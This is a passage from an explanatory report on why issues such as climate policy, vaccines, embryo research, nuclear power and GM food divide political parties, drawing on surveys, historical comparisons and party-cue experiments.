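The two researchers use their results to challenge the usual story about industry and think tanks. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, they argue there is little evidence that the misinformation campaign reached the public directly or influenced it much. George Marshall, founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replies that oil companies and libertarian think tanks supplied the arguments that filled a gap in public understanding. He adds that a confident performer with a good story will usually beat a nervous scientist who keeps mentioning uncertainties.

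The two explanations are more compatible than the debate suggests. A Republican voter might turn against climate policy because Gore supported it, then repeat a think tank's argument after hearing it from a Republican politician or reading it in a newspaper. The surveys taken around the time of Kyoto can't separate the two influences because the administration's campaign coincided with the think tanks' busiest year.

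Other research supports the view that Republicans learned their doubts from politics. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two subjects on which many conservatives disagree with the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical about climate change, but no more likely to reject evolution. If they simply distrusted scientists, following the news should have mattered for both subjects or for neither.

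People also learn what their side thinks from sources other than the news. The econometrician Jan Magnus reports that social pressure shapes American opinion on climate change much more than the media does. The same research suggests that if only right-wing news were available, concern about the climate in Democratic counties would rise slightly, which looks like the reverse of the backlash among Republicans.

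### Could the parties have stayed together?

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts analysis, argued in 2024 that the split was avoidable. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his argument, attributes the split mainly to choices by particular people. Environmentalists and climate scientists sought allies among Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who would still have listened. That neglect and the badly designed proposals of the 1990s gave fossil-fuel companies a chance to win over the Republican Party.

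Heninger argues that belief in small government can't by itself explain why Republicans turned against environmental policy. They held that belief in the 1980s as well as the 2000s, but turned against environmental policy only in the later period. Britain's Conservative prime minister Margaret Thatcher shared much of Reagan's outlook, yet she called for international action on climate change at the United Nations in 1989.

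In a 2023 Gallup poll on 24 issues, the partisan gap was widest on two, health care and whether to put environmental protection ahead of energy production. Guber points out that American parties have moved apart on almost everything, partly because conservatives left the Democratic Party and moderates left the Republican Party. That trend must explain some of the gap on the environment, but not why that gap became wider than most others.

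His international evidence comes from a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 17 rich countries and territories. It compared how willing people on the left and right were to change the way they live to reduce climate change. The difference in the United States was almost twice as large as anywhere else. There was no significant difference in Britain, Spain, Japan, Taiwan, Singapore, France or South Korea, even though people in France and South Korea reported strong conflict between supporters of different parties.

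Willingness to change one's own habits differs from support for climate policy, and the choice of question affects the result. Guber cites an earlier Pew survey, from 2015, in which people on the left were more likely than people on the right to call climate change a major threat in Britain, Australia, Canada and Germany. She notes that such divides may be typical of rich democracies with high emissions and large reserves of fossil fuel. Apart from Britain, the seven places on Heninger's list import almost all their coal, oil and gas, so they have few local producers to fight over. The comparison shows that a divide as wide as the American one is unusual, but not that American environmentalists could have avoided it.

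In a mock peer review of Heninger's report, written in the style of an academic conference, a critic objected that Heninger rejects the alternative explanations he can think of and then accepts his own because it is the one that remains, which is a weak way to explain a historical trend with many causes. Heninger also doesn't say exactly what environmentalists should have done differently or show that it would have worked. The critic found little support for his claim that Republicans and conservative think tanks were open to an alliance, and none for the claim that environmentalists dealt only with Democrats. Heninger places much of the blame on Clinton and Gore, who were politicians with their own aims and did not run the environmental movement.

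Some evidence does support Heninger's claim that Republicans were available. Most had voted for the 1990 Clean Air Act, and few think tanks had published anything on climate change before 1996. Even after the 1994 election, some Republicans who objected to their party's attacks on environmental law founded a group called Republicans for Environmental Protection. The messenger can also matter. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people appeals about climate change and found that attributing them to Republican or military leaders could make them more effective. But the experiment only attributed appeals to Republican leaders, whereas a real Republican champion would have had to face the party's donors and primary voters.

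The critic argues instead that the split was inevitable, because environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had opposite interests and both were powerful enough to gain the backing of a major party. The conflict became acute in the 1990s because governments then first proposed policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits. This theory explains why the Montreal Protocol passed so easily, since CFCs were one family of chemicals with a limited range of uses, while almost every business and household depended on fossil fuels. It also fits the timing of the think tanks' publications, which were most frequent when a binding treaty was closest.

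The theory explains why a fight broke out better than it explains why the fight followed party lines. Democrats controlled Congress when the energy tax failed, and labour unions joined the campaign against climate policy. Robert Byrd, the Democratic sponsor of the Byrd-Hagel resolution, represented the coal state of West Virginia. A conflict over fossil fuels could have divided both parties by region, much as civil rights had divided the Democrats. The theory also can't explain why the gap between the parties kept growing after many companies changed course. BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, and by 2001 the coalition no longer existed.

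A hard fight over climate policy was therefore probably unavoidable once governments considered binding limits, and Republicans, as the party closer to business, were always more likely to oppose them. The size of the divide seems much less inevitable. Voters were nearly united in 1990 and split over the next two decades by following their leaders, who had made choices about whom to work with and what to propose. Heninger has not shown that different choices by environmentalists would have been enough to limit the divide. To test that, historians would need evidence of which Republicans the movement approached, what it offered them and how they responded.

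### Did having a party help the environmental movement?

Heninger also concluded that the split had hurt environmentalists. After 1990, support for more environmental spending fell sharply among Republicans and stayed about the same among Democrats, so total support fell. In Gallup's polling on global warming, support was roughly level from 2001 to 2021.

Conflict between the parties did not reliably draw attention to environmental problems either. Heninger measured how often books in Google's database mentioned them. References to acid rain, deforestation and endangered species peaked in the early 1990s. Mentions of climate change stalled in the 1990s and began to grow again in the mid-2000s.

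His count of major environmental laws and amendments is highest for the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s and much lower afterwards. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States signed another four between 1989 and 2001, including Kyoto, but the Senate never ratified them. Presidents have since relied on agreements that don't need the Senate's approval, which their successors can cancel. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden, and withdrew again after Trump returned to office.

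In these comparisons, the movement achieved less after the split than before it, but the split may not be the reason. Congress had already passed the basic laws on air, water and toxic waste by 1990, so there was less left to do, and the remaining problems were more expensive to solve. Support for government spending of all kinds fell in the early 1990s. The number of laws is also a crude measure, because one large law can matter more than several small ones. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats passed alone, contained the largest subsidies for clean energy in American history. Republicans scaled back many of them in 2025, once they controlled Congress and the presidency.

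A comparison with the 1970s also cannot show what would have happened to climate policy if neither party had adopted the issue. Heninger's critic suggests that, without Gore, both parties might have ignored the problem. Gore lost the 2000 presidential election by a few hundred votes in Florida, and the alliance with Democrats might have looked like a good strategy if he had won.

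## Why did other disputed technologies take different political paths?

The American split over the environment had several possible causes at once, so a single history can't show which mattered most. It helps to compare cases that were alike in many ways but took different political paths, such as two vaccines in one country or one technology in two countries.

### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

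Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex and cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mainly in the cervix. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating American children against both. With little argument, states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for school. When dozens of state legislatures considered doing the same for the HPV vaccine, all but one refused.

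Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame the political dispute over the HPV vaccine on the way its manufacturer, Merck, introduced it. Normally, a state's public-health board decides which vaccines schools require, using powers delegated by the legislature. Interest groups have little influence over these boards, so they have little reason to campaign. Most parents first hear of a new vaccine from a paediatrician they chose themselves.

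Merck took a faster route by asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for accelerated approval, which the agency could justify only for women, because of the danger of cervical cancer. The vaccine therefore reached the market in 2006 for girls and women only, and the CDC recommended it for girls aged 11 or 12. Newspapers and magazines debated whether it would encourage promiscuity.

Merck also paid Women in Government to lobby state legislatures for school mandates. Kahan and Landrum describe the group as well known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion, which made religious conservatives suspicious. Merck also tried to win over conservatives by contributing to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas. In 2007 Perry ordered schools to require the vaccine. Journalists then uncovered the contributions, the legislature overturned the order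 before anyone had received a dose under it, and Merck ended its lobbying campaign. The public already distrusted the industry, and *How Did We Get Here* cites a poll from that year in which about 70 per cent of Americans agreed that drug companies put profits ahead of people.

Kahan and Landrum think Merck's HPV vaccine would probably have been added quietly to lists of vaccines required for school if the company had waited. The FDA approved it for boys in 2009, after an ordinary review. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine unless legislatures made it compulsory. But a rival company was preparing its own HPV vaccine, and some critics suspected that Merck wanted to secure the market first. Public-health experts warned at the time that Merck's campaign would cause a political fight, but no agency was responsible for acting on their warnings.

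In 2015 Rhode Island required the HPV vaccine through the ordinary administrative process, which supports their argument, but one small state is weak evidence of what would have happened in the other 49. According to *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States*, only Virginia, Rhode Island, Hawaii and the District of Columbia require it for school. Virginia's legislature acted after Merck agreed to open a factory there, and *The feminization of HPV* notes that parents could opt out so easily that the law was unenforceable.

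The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines also differed in ways unrelated to Merck's campaign. Kahan and Landrum date the approval of the hepatitis B vaccine to the late 1990s, but *Global challenges of implementing human papillomavirus vaccines* gives prices showing that it was already on sale in the early 1980s, so doctors had used it for years before most schools required it. The CDC also recommended it for infants from 1991, and parents of a newborn have less reason to think about sex than parents of an 11-year-old.

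In interviews reported in *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries*, some American policymakers also objected to an HPV mandate because they thought schools should require vaccines only against diseases that spread easily in classrooms. Hepatitis B doesn't spread easily in classrooms either, so that objection can't fully explain the fight over HPV. Merck's campaign probably turned an existing moral objection into a national fight. The fight didn't follow party lines neatly, since a Republican governor issued the Texas order and a Republican legislature overturned it.

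### How vaccination came to divide the parties

COVID-19 vaccination divided Americans by party much more clearly. In April 2021, when many willing people were still waiting for a dose, surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, found that 42 per cent of unvaccinated adults were Republicans or leaned that way and 36 per cent were Democrats or leaned that way. By September, KFF found that 90 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans had received at least one dose. Two months later, Republicans and Republican leaners were 41 per cent of adults but 60 per cent of the unvaccinated. Party predicted whether someone was vaccinated better than age, race, education or insurance did, according to KFF's *Unvaccinated Adults are Now More Than Three Times as Likely to Lean Republican* (2021).

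Government mandates can't have started this divide, because it was growing before President Biden announced the main federal ones in September 2021. *Politics in Public Health* compared counties' vaccination of people aged 65 and over before and after Biden took office that January. In the following month, each extra percentage point of Trump's lead over Biden in a county was associated with a further fall of about 0.9 per cent in daily vaccinations. Trump's administration had funded the vaccines' rapid development, which might have made Republicans proud of them. The change of president may have turned the vaccines into a Democratic cause, although the comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes that winter.

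Mandates then gave the parties another issue to fight over. *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes* describes how quickly opinion on mandates split by party during 2021. *Behind political affiliation* found that vaccination rates in safely Democratic and safely Republican counties moved further apart after that spring.

The pattern also appeared in Italy. *Resistance to COVID-19 vaccination and the social contract* reports an Italian survey in which 9.6 per cent of supporters of right-wing parties were unvaccinated, compared with 1.5 per cent of supporters of left-wing parties. That gap of about eight points is much smaller than the American one, and the right-wing parties' supporters also differed among themselves.

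*Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* (Motta, 2023) raised the possibility that the dispute over COVID-19 vaccines would spread to other vaccines. The timing of a fall in Republican support for school vaccine requirements is consistent with this. According to Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025), the share of Republicans who supported requiring the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in public schools fell from 79 per cent in 2019 to 57 per cent in 2023 and 52 per cent in 2025, while the share of Democrats stayed about the same. Republicans had turned against the requirement much more than against the vaccine itself. In 2025, 78 per cent of them still thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 92 per cent of Democrats.

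Overall support for childhood vaccines has since recovered slightly. In Gallup's October 2026 poll, 72 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children, up from 69 per cent in 2024 but down from 84 per cent in 2019 (Brenan, 2026, *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*). Walker (2026) reports in *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* that 93 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans rejected the idea that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent.

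The share of kindergarten pupils with the required MMR doses fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26, below the 95 per cent that usually prevents measles from spreading. In the latest school year alone, the share exempt from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent, according to Axios's *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026). Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) attributes the rise in exemptions entirely to parents claiming them for religious or personal reasons.

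Even the hepatitis B vaccine has become politically contentious. In KFF's January 2026 poll, 85 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans were confident that it was safe for children. The expert committee that advises the CDC had also become part of the conflict. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all its members in June 2025, and that December their replacements voted to stop recommending the vaccine for every newborn. Bloomberg Law's *CDC Panel Reverses Call to Give Newborns Hepatitis B Shot* (2025) called this the new committee's most consequential decision.

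In January 2026 federal officials approved a new childhood schedule without going through the committee. A court suspended that schedule in March, and in May President Trump issued an executive order that treated the schedule as a guide for future changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026). Delegating vaccine decisions to experts had kept them out of political conflict for decades, but only while both parties accepted the experts' role. The split is still incomplete, as KFF (2026) found in October that confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines remained high among supporters of both parties.

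### Embryo research in Britain and the United States

British and American politicians both had to decide how to handle research on human embryos after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create embryos outside the body, and scientists wanted to study them. Opponents of abortion objected that this research destroyed human life.

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended that scientists with a licence from a new public authority be allowed to study an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point, the first sign of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Anyone could check whether a laboratory had obeyed the limit, though it did not settle when life begins. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed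 all research on embryos.

The dispute continued after the report. In February 1985 members of Parliament voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, then an Ulster Unionist, that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed after its opponents used up the time for debate. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists began to campaign. In April 1990 the House of Commons approved research up to 14 days by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began issuing licences the following year.

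The 1990 decision was a free vote, in which party leaders don't tell their members how to vote. Each large party had members on both sides. Free votes on such questions were customary, but leaders could have broken the custom. In 2008 Gordon Brown's Labour government planned to instruct its members to support a new embryo bill, and allowed free votes on the most disputed parts only after Catholic ministers objected.

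American experts had reached the 14-day limit earlier, in 1979, when a federal Ethics Advisory Board concluded that research within that period could be acceptable. Federal rules required the board to review any such project before the government could pay for it, but the board's mandate ran out in 1980 and the government did not renew it. Private laboratories could continue without federal money. The American argument therefore became about whether to spend taxes on the research, and Congress and the president returned to it repeatedly. Since 1996, Congress's annual spending bills have included a ban on funding research that destroys embryos.

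The argument became much more prominent after 1998, when scientists in Wisconsin first grew human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell cultures that already existed. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, campaigned against the limit in 2004. The House voted to relax it in 2005, with support from 93 per cent of Democrats (187 of 201) and 22 per cent of Republicans (50 of 230). Bush vetoed the bill in 2006, his first veto as president, and Barack Obama removed the limit in 2009.

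People who favour expert commissions often cite Warnock, but the American board gave a similar answer and that wasn't enough to settle the issue. In Britain, Parliament turned the limit into law and let a licensing authority decide on individual projects. American politicians left the decision to budgets and presidential orders, so each new president could reverse it. Abortion had also become a party issue in the United States by the 1990s, while British parties still treated it as a matter of conscience. Even so, some Republican opponents of abortion, including Senator Orrin Hatch, supported stem-cell research.

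### Nuclear power in France and Germany

France and West Germany both wanted to depend less on imported oil after prices rose sharply in 1973. In March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that the state electricity company would order 13 large reactors within two years. Parliament did not vote on the plan. Opponents held large protests, and a demonstrator died at one in 1977, but no major party took up their cause. The Gaullists on the right and the Communists and their allied trade union on the left all supported nuclear power. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, cancelled one disputed plant after becoming president in 1981 and continued the rest of the programme.

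German opponents had more ways to be heard. In 1975 they occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, and the authorities eventually abandoned the project. The Green party formed in 1980 and entered the national parliament in 1983 with 5.6 per cent of the vote, just above the legal minimum of 5 per cent. The Social Democrats, who had promoted nuclear power in government, turned against it after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In coalition with the Greens, they passed a law in 2002 to close all the country's nuclear plants.

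Angela Merkel's conservative government extended the plants' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The parties had been divided over the plants, but that June they largely agreed, and parliament voted 513 to 79 to close them. By the time the last three stopped in April 2023, the parties were divided again, and 59 per cent of Germans said in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that closing them was wrong.

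The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued in 1986 that institutions explained much of the difference between countries. German courts and state governments could delay a nuclear plant, while French opponents faced a centralised state that could build quickly. Electoral systems mattered too, because a French party with 5.6 per cent of the vote would usually have won few seats or none. But France also had nuclear weapons and little coal, while Germany had a large coal industry and a peace movement that linked reactors with weapons. French agreement wasn't permanent. In 2015 a Socialist government that had allied with the Greens passed a law to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half, and parliament dropped the target in 2023.

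Nuclear power has a smaller partisan gap in the United States than any other energy source, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*. In its survey, 69 per cent of Republicans and 52 per cent of Democrats wanted more nuclear plants. Republicans have been more favourable every time Pew has asked since 2016.

Whether that gap is shrinking depends on the question. In March 2026 Gallup asked which energy sources the country should emphasise more:

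| Energy source | Republicans wanting more emphasis | Democrats wanting more emphasis | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 52% | 42% | 10 points |
| Natural gas | 59% | 28% | 31 points |
| Solar | 38% | 87% | 49 points |
| Wind | 22% | 81% | 59 points |

The Center of the American Experiment notes in *Popularity of nuclear power up, wind/solar down* that Democratic support for nuclear power had risen by 10 points since 2021, and Republican support more slowly. The gap on this question therefore seems to have narrowed. But when Gallup asked in March 2025 whether people favoured or opposed nuclear energy, 74 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were in favour, a gap of 28 points. The Republican share had grown by 12 points in two years, while the Democratic share had hardly moved. Democrats may want a little more nuclear power to limit climate change, even if they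 don't like it.

Lawmakers have mostly agreed on nuclear power. A 2024 bill that included measures to speed up reactor licensing passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and the House by 393 to 13. Wind and solar power have become more partisan. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that most Republicans now want the country to prioritize fossil fuels, a reversal of their position in 2020.

### Genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

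American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996, and the first shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn. In March, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that eating beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Many Europeans were therefore unwilling to trust regulators about another food.

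Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products, and from 1999 to 2004 several governments blocked new approvals across the European Union. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. A 2015 law allowed member countries to ban GM crops that the Union had approved, and more than half of the countries did so.

Europeans fought hard over GM crops but didn't divide neatly into left and right. Green parties led much of the opposition, but some right-wing governments also opposed the crops. France's conservative government banned a type of GM maize in 2008, and the constitution that Viktor Orbán's government adopted in Hungary in 2011 calls for farming without GM organisms.

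In the United States, the FDA decided in 1992 to treat most GM foods like any other food, with no special label. Many Americans were still uneasy, but this had almost nothing to do with party. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats thought GM foods were worse for people's health than other foods.

Neither public fear of GM food nor heavy spending by industry was enough to create a partisan gap. Campaigners tried to use the fear to win compulsory labels. In 2012 Californians rejected them by 51 to 49 per cent, after food and biotechnology companies spent more than 40 million dollars opposing the proposal. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, but two years later Congress replaced it with a weaker national rule, which passed the Senate by 63 to 30 with votes from both parties. Farm states elected both Democrats and Republicans, and no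 presidential candidate had made GM food a central issue.

### Which causes recur?

| Case | Who bore the cost or risk | Was a mandate proposed? | Did one party's politicians champion a side? | Did an expert body act first? | Did it touch an existing moral dispute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine, US, before 2020 | Families | Yes, through health boards | No | Yes | Slightly (sex) | Little conflict |
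| HPV vaccine, US | Families | Yes, through legislatures | Perry, against much of his party | Yes, but Merck went around the usual boards | Yes (sex, parents' authority) | Moral conflict, partly across party lines |
| COVID-19 vaccines, US | Most adults | Yes, after the gap had begun to grow | Yes | Yes | Partly (personal freedom) | Wide partisan gap |
| Embryo research, Britain | No large economic group | No | No | Yes | Yes (abortion) | Parties divided internally |
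| Embryo research, US | Taxpayers, some of whom objected | No | Yes | Yes, but its mandate ran out | Yes (abortion) | Lawmakers divided by party |
| Nuclear power, France | People near plants | No | No major party opposed it | Yes | Slightly (weapons) | Support from left and right |
| Nuclear power, Germany | People near plants | No | Yes, the Greens | Yes | Partly (peace movement) | Party conflict, agreement, then conflict again |
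| GM food, Europe | Consumers, as they saw it | Yes, labels | Greens, then others | Yes | Partly (interfering with nature) | Opposition across parties |
| GM food, US | Consumers, as they saw it | Yes, labels | No | Yes | Slightly | Distrust without a partisan gap |

The clearest pattern is that parties divided where leading politicians took opposite sides. Politicians did so over COVID-19 vaccines, American stem-cell research and German nuclear power, but not over hepatitis B vaccination or American GM food. However, leading politicians taking opposite sides is close to what it means for an issue to divide parties, and they may have done so because their voters were already dividing.

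Moral disputes also recur, but the two countries' experience with embryos suggests that these disputes divide parties mainly where the parties have already taken sides on them. Mandates explain less of the conflict. States required the hepatitis B vaccine without much trouble, while stem-cell research caused conflict even though nobody proposed to make anyone take part in it. Experts acted early in every case, so their involvement alone can't explain the different outcomes. Whether politicians left decisions to them mattered more.

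Differences in risk and cost don't explain the political outcomes well either. People living near reactors faced similar risks in France and Germany, yet the politics of nuclear power differed between the two countries. Costs may still affect how hard people fight a policy that would hurt them, as the contrast between cheap limits on ozone-destroying chemicals and expensive limits on fossil fuels suggests.

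Nine cases can't show which of these causes is decisive. Even if each of the five causes were simply present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and most of those combinations do not appear in the table. Whether a cause was present is often a matter of judgement, and sometimes depends on the date. The cases have influenced one another, as when the fight over COVID-19 vaccines probably changed how Republicans saw the hepatitis B vaccine. Well-known disputes are also a poor sample of technologies. Historians seldom study technologies that nobody fought over, and moral objections or proposed mandates might be just as common among those.

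## How do party leaders move their voters on a new issue?

To find out whether politicians divide voters or follow them, political scientists have checked who changed position first. They have also run experiments in which they tell some people, but not others, where their party stands.

### Receiving and accepting a message

Much of this research starts from a model by the political scientist John Zaller. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller argued that people receive political messages, accept some of them, and answer survey questions using whichever of the accepted ones come to mind. A message can change someone's view only if that person both receives and accepts it:

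*chance that a message changes a view = chance of receiving it × chance of accepting it once received*

Suppose a Democratic leader calls for the rule in the earlier example, which would make companies test a new technology before selling it. Suppose also that attentive voters, who follow political news closely, receive 80 per cent of such messages, while inattentive voters receive 20 per cent. All voters accept 70 per cent of the messages they receive from their own party and 10 per cent of those from the other party.

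| | Democrats who change their view | Republicans who change their view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive voters | 80% × 70% = 56% | 80% × 10% = 8% | 48 points |
| Inattentive voters | 20% × 70% = 14% | 20% × 10% = 2% | 12 points |

In this example, attentive voters are no more loyal to their party than inattentive voters, but they hear four times as much from its leaders. They therefore split first, and the gap between the parties is four times as wide among them.

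In Zaller's full model, attention also affects whether people accept a message. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the theory, explains that people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict. An inattentive Republican might hear about the testing rule without learning that Democrats proposed it. If inattentive Republicans accept 40 per cent of the messages they receive instead of 10 per cent, 8 in 100 of them change their view instead of 2, and the gap among inattentive voters shrinks from 12 points to 6.

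Republicans who follow the news only moderately may be the easiest for a Democratic leader to win over. They hear enough of the leader's messages to be persuaded but often miss the signals that would make them wary. For example, if they receive half of the messages and accept 30 per cent of those, 15 in 100 change their view, compared with 8 in 100 among both the most and the least attentive Republicans.

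Voters usually hear from both sides, so Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing streams of messages, with the Vietnam War as the main example. In the mid-1960s, when most leaders of both parties supported the war, Americans who followed politics closely were more likely to support it, whatever their general outlook. By 1970 leaders had divided, and attentive liberals and conservatives had moved far apart. This pattern fits Tesler's finding that conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical about climate change.

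The last step in the model explains why survey answers can be unstable. Someone who has accepted three arguments for the testing rule and one against will usually say they support it. The same person may say they oppose it a day after reading a news story that repeats the argument against. A shift in the polls can therefore reflect what people have recently heard, without a lasting change in what they believe.

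Zaller later thought his book had given leaders too much credit. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* defends the book's basic model but accepts that it explains only one kind of public opinion, the positions people state in surveys after hearing from politicians. People also hold opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, including some they may be unable to put into words for an interviewer.

### Do politicians or voters divide first?

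*Issue Evolution* (1989), by the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson, argues that when race became a party issue in the United States, politicians divided before voters did. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Civil Rights Act, which Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, had voted against in the Senate. Each party's activists then moved in the same direction as its leaders. Voters gradually noticed that the parties differed, formed stronger feelings about the difference, and brought their racial views and their party into line. This last step took years, partly because it depended on young people choosing a party for the first time.

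Abortion seems to have followed a similar course. Greg Adams (1997) compared votes in Congress with opinion surveys from the early 1970s onwards and found that lawmakers divided before voters did.

Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders proposed a different explanation in 1998. They argued that many voters already held fairly consistent liberal or conservative views and could see which party suited them once party leaders made their positions clear. In *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders accepts that race set off the change in American politics but thinks Carmines and Stimson's account of how it spread is incomplete. He argues that voters influenced leaders at least as much as the reverse.

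Even the history of race offers some support for this view. In *Racial Realignment* (2016), Eric Schickler showed that northern Democratic voters and state parties had moved towards civil rights by the 1940s, well before the national leaders took opposite sides. Johnson and Goldwater may have completed a division that voters and state parties had begun.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a new issue:

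| | If politicians lead | If voters' existing ideology leads |
|---|---|---|
| Before leaders take sides | Little connection between party and opinion | Opinions already follow people's views on business, regulation and government |
| After leaders take sides | Attentive supporters adopt their leaders' position | People recognise which party shares their position |
| If a leader changes sides | Most supporters follow | Many keep their view |

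Both theories predict that the partisan gap will widen once leaders take sides, so a widening gap cannot show which is right. More useful evidence comes from what people think before then and how they respond when a leader changes position.

There is evidence for both the leader-led and voter-led theories in the case of AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found in *How new issues become polarized* (2026) that early AI policy lacked established party cues. By 2026, views in Congress largely tracked party, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, which looks like the beginning of an issue evolution. Yet Borwein and colleagues found that voters' beliefs about who would gain and lose from AI already followed party lines, which is easier to explain if ideology came first. Saunders expects voters' existing commitments on technology and regulation to determine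 their positions on AI, whoever is making policy in Washington. Saunders has a stake in that prediction as one of the two scholars who proposed the voter-led theory.

### Experiments with party cues

An experiment can show whether people change their opinion because of their party. The experimenter describes the same policy to everyone but randomly varies which party or leader is said to support it. Any average difference in opinion between the groups must come from the party or leader named, because the groups are otherwise alike.

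In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen had liberal and conservative undergraduates read about either a generous welfare plan, which paid a family with one child about $800 a month, or a strict one, which paid about $250. When the students didn't know where the parties stood, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When they did know, they supported whichever plan their own party backed, and the plan's content made almost no difference. The students said they had judged the plan on its merits, but they expected other people to follow their parties.

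Cohen's samples were small, the plans were extreme, and students may have weaker views on welfare than older adults. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran a larger test, with about 1,300 American adults, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Donald Trump was an unusual case because he had made statements both for and against a range of controversial policies, as BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* explains. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some people that he supported a liberal position, such as a higher minimum wage, and others that he supported the conservative one.

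Republicans moved towards whichever position the researchers attributed to Trump. Strong Republicans and people who called themselves conservative were among the most likely to follow, even when the position was liberal. If voters mainly chose leaders who shared their ideology, these groups should have resisted the liberal positions.

People who knew little about politics were also especially likely to follow Trump. This is consistent with Zaller's prediction that attentive voters split first, because experimenters deliver the message to everyone, so only the chance of accepting it varies. Outside an experiment, many of these people would never have heard what Trump thought about the minimum wage. Experiments can therefore show how strongly a cue affects those who hear it, but can exaggerate its effect on the whole electorate.

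Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard (2021) avoided this problem by studying real changes of position in Denmark. In 2010 the centre-right government cut the time people could claim unemployment benefits from four years to two. The following January, the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed phasing out a popular early-retirement scheme that his party had long promised to protect. Slothuus and Bisgaard surveyed the same people five times around these two events and found that supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially when their party did, even if the new position contradicted what they had said before.

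Rasmussen's government also gave reasons for the cuts, including the state of public finances after the financial crisis, so the study measures the combined effect of the party's position and its arguments. It still shows that voters in a country with many parties follow their party on a familiar subject that affects their income. They should follow it even more readily on a new technology, because fewer of them already have an opinion to give up.

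In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same American voters to examine what happened when an issue became prominent during a campaign, such as George W. Bush's proposal in 2000 to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions. Once voters learned where the candidates stood, they tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred. Few switched candidates because of the policy.

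### When information competes with loyalty

Participants in most experiments on party cues learn very little about the policy itself, so they have little besides the cues to judge it by. John Bullock (2011) tested what happens when people know more. In two experiments, with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults, participants read a 16-paragraph news article about changes to a health-care programme, with ten paragraphs describing the policy. Bullock varied the content of the policy and the parties' positions on it, and found that the content affected people's attitudes at least as much as the party cues did. The cues also did not stop people from thinking about the policy.

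This differs from Cohen's result, even though Cohen's students had also read details of the welfare plans. Bullock's samples were far larger and more typical, so they are the better guide to ordinary voters. But Bullock pointed out that people rarely have even modest information about a policy, so the experiment's conditions are uncommon.

More recent research by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), also found that clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues. Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. Voters may follow their party because they lack facts about the policy, which thinking harder would not give them.

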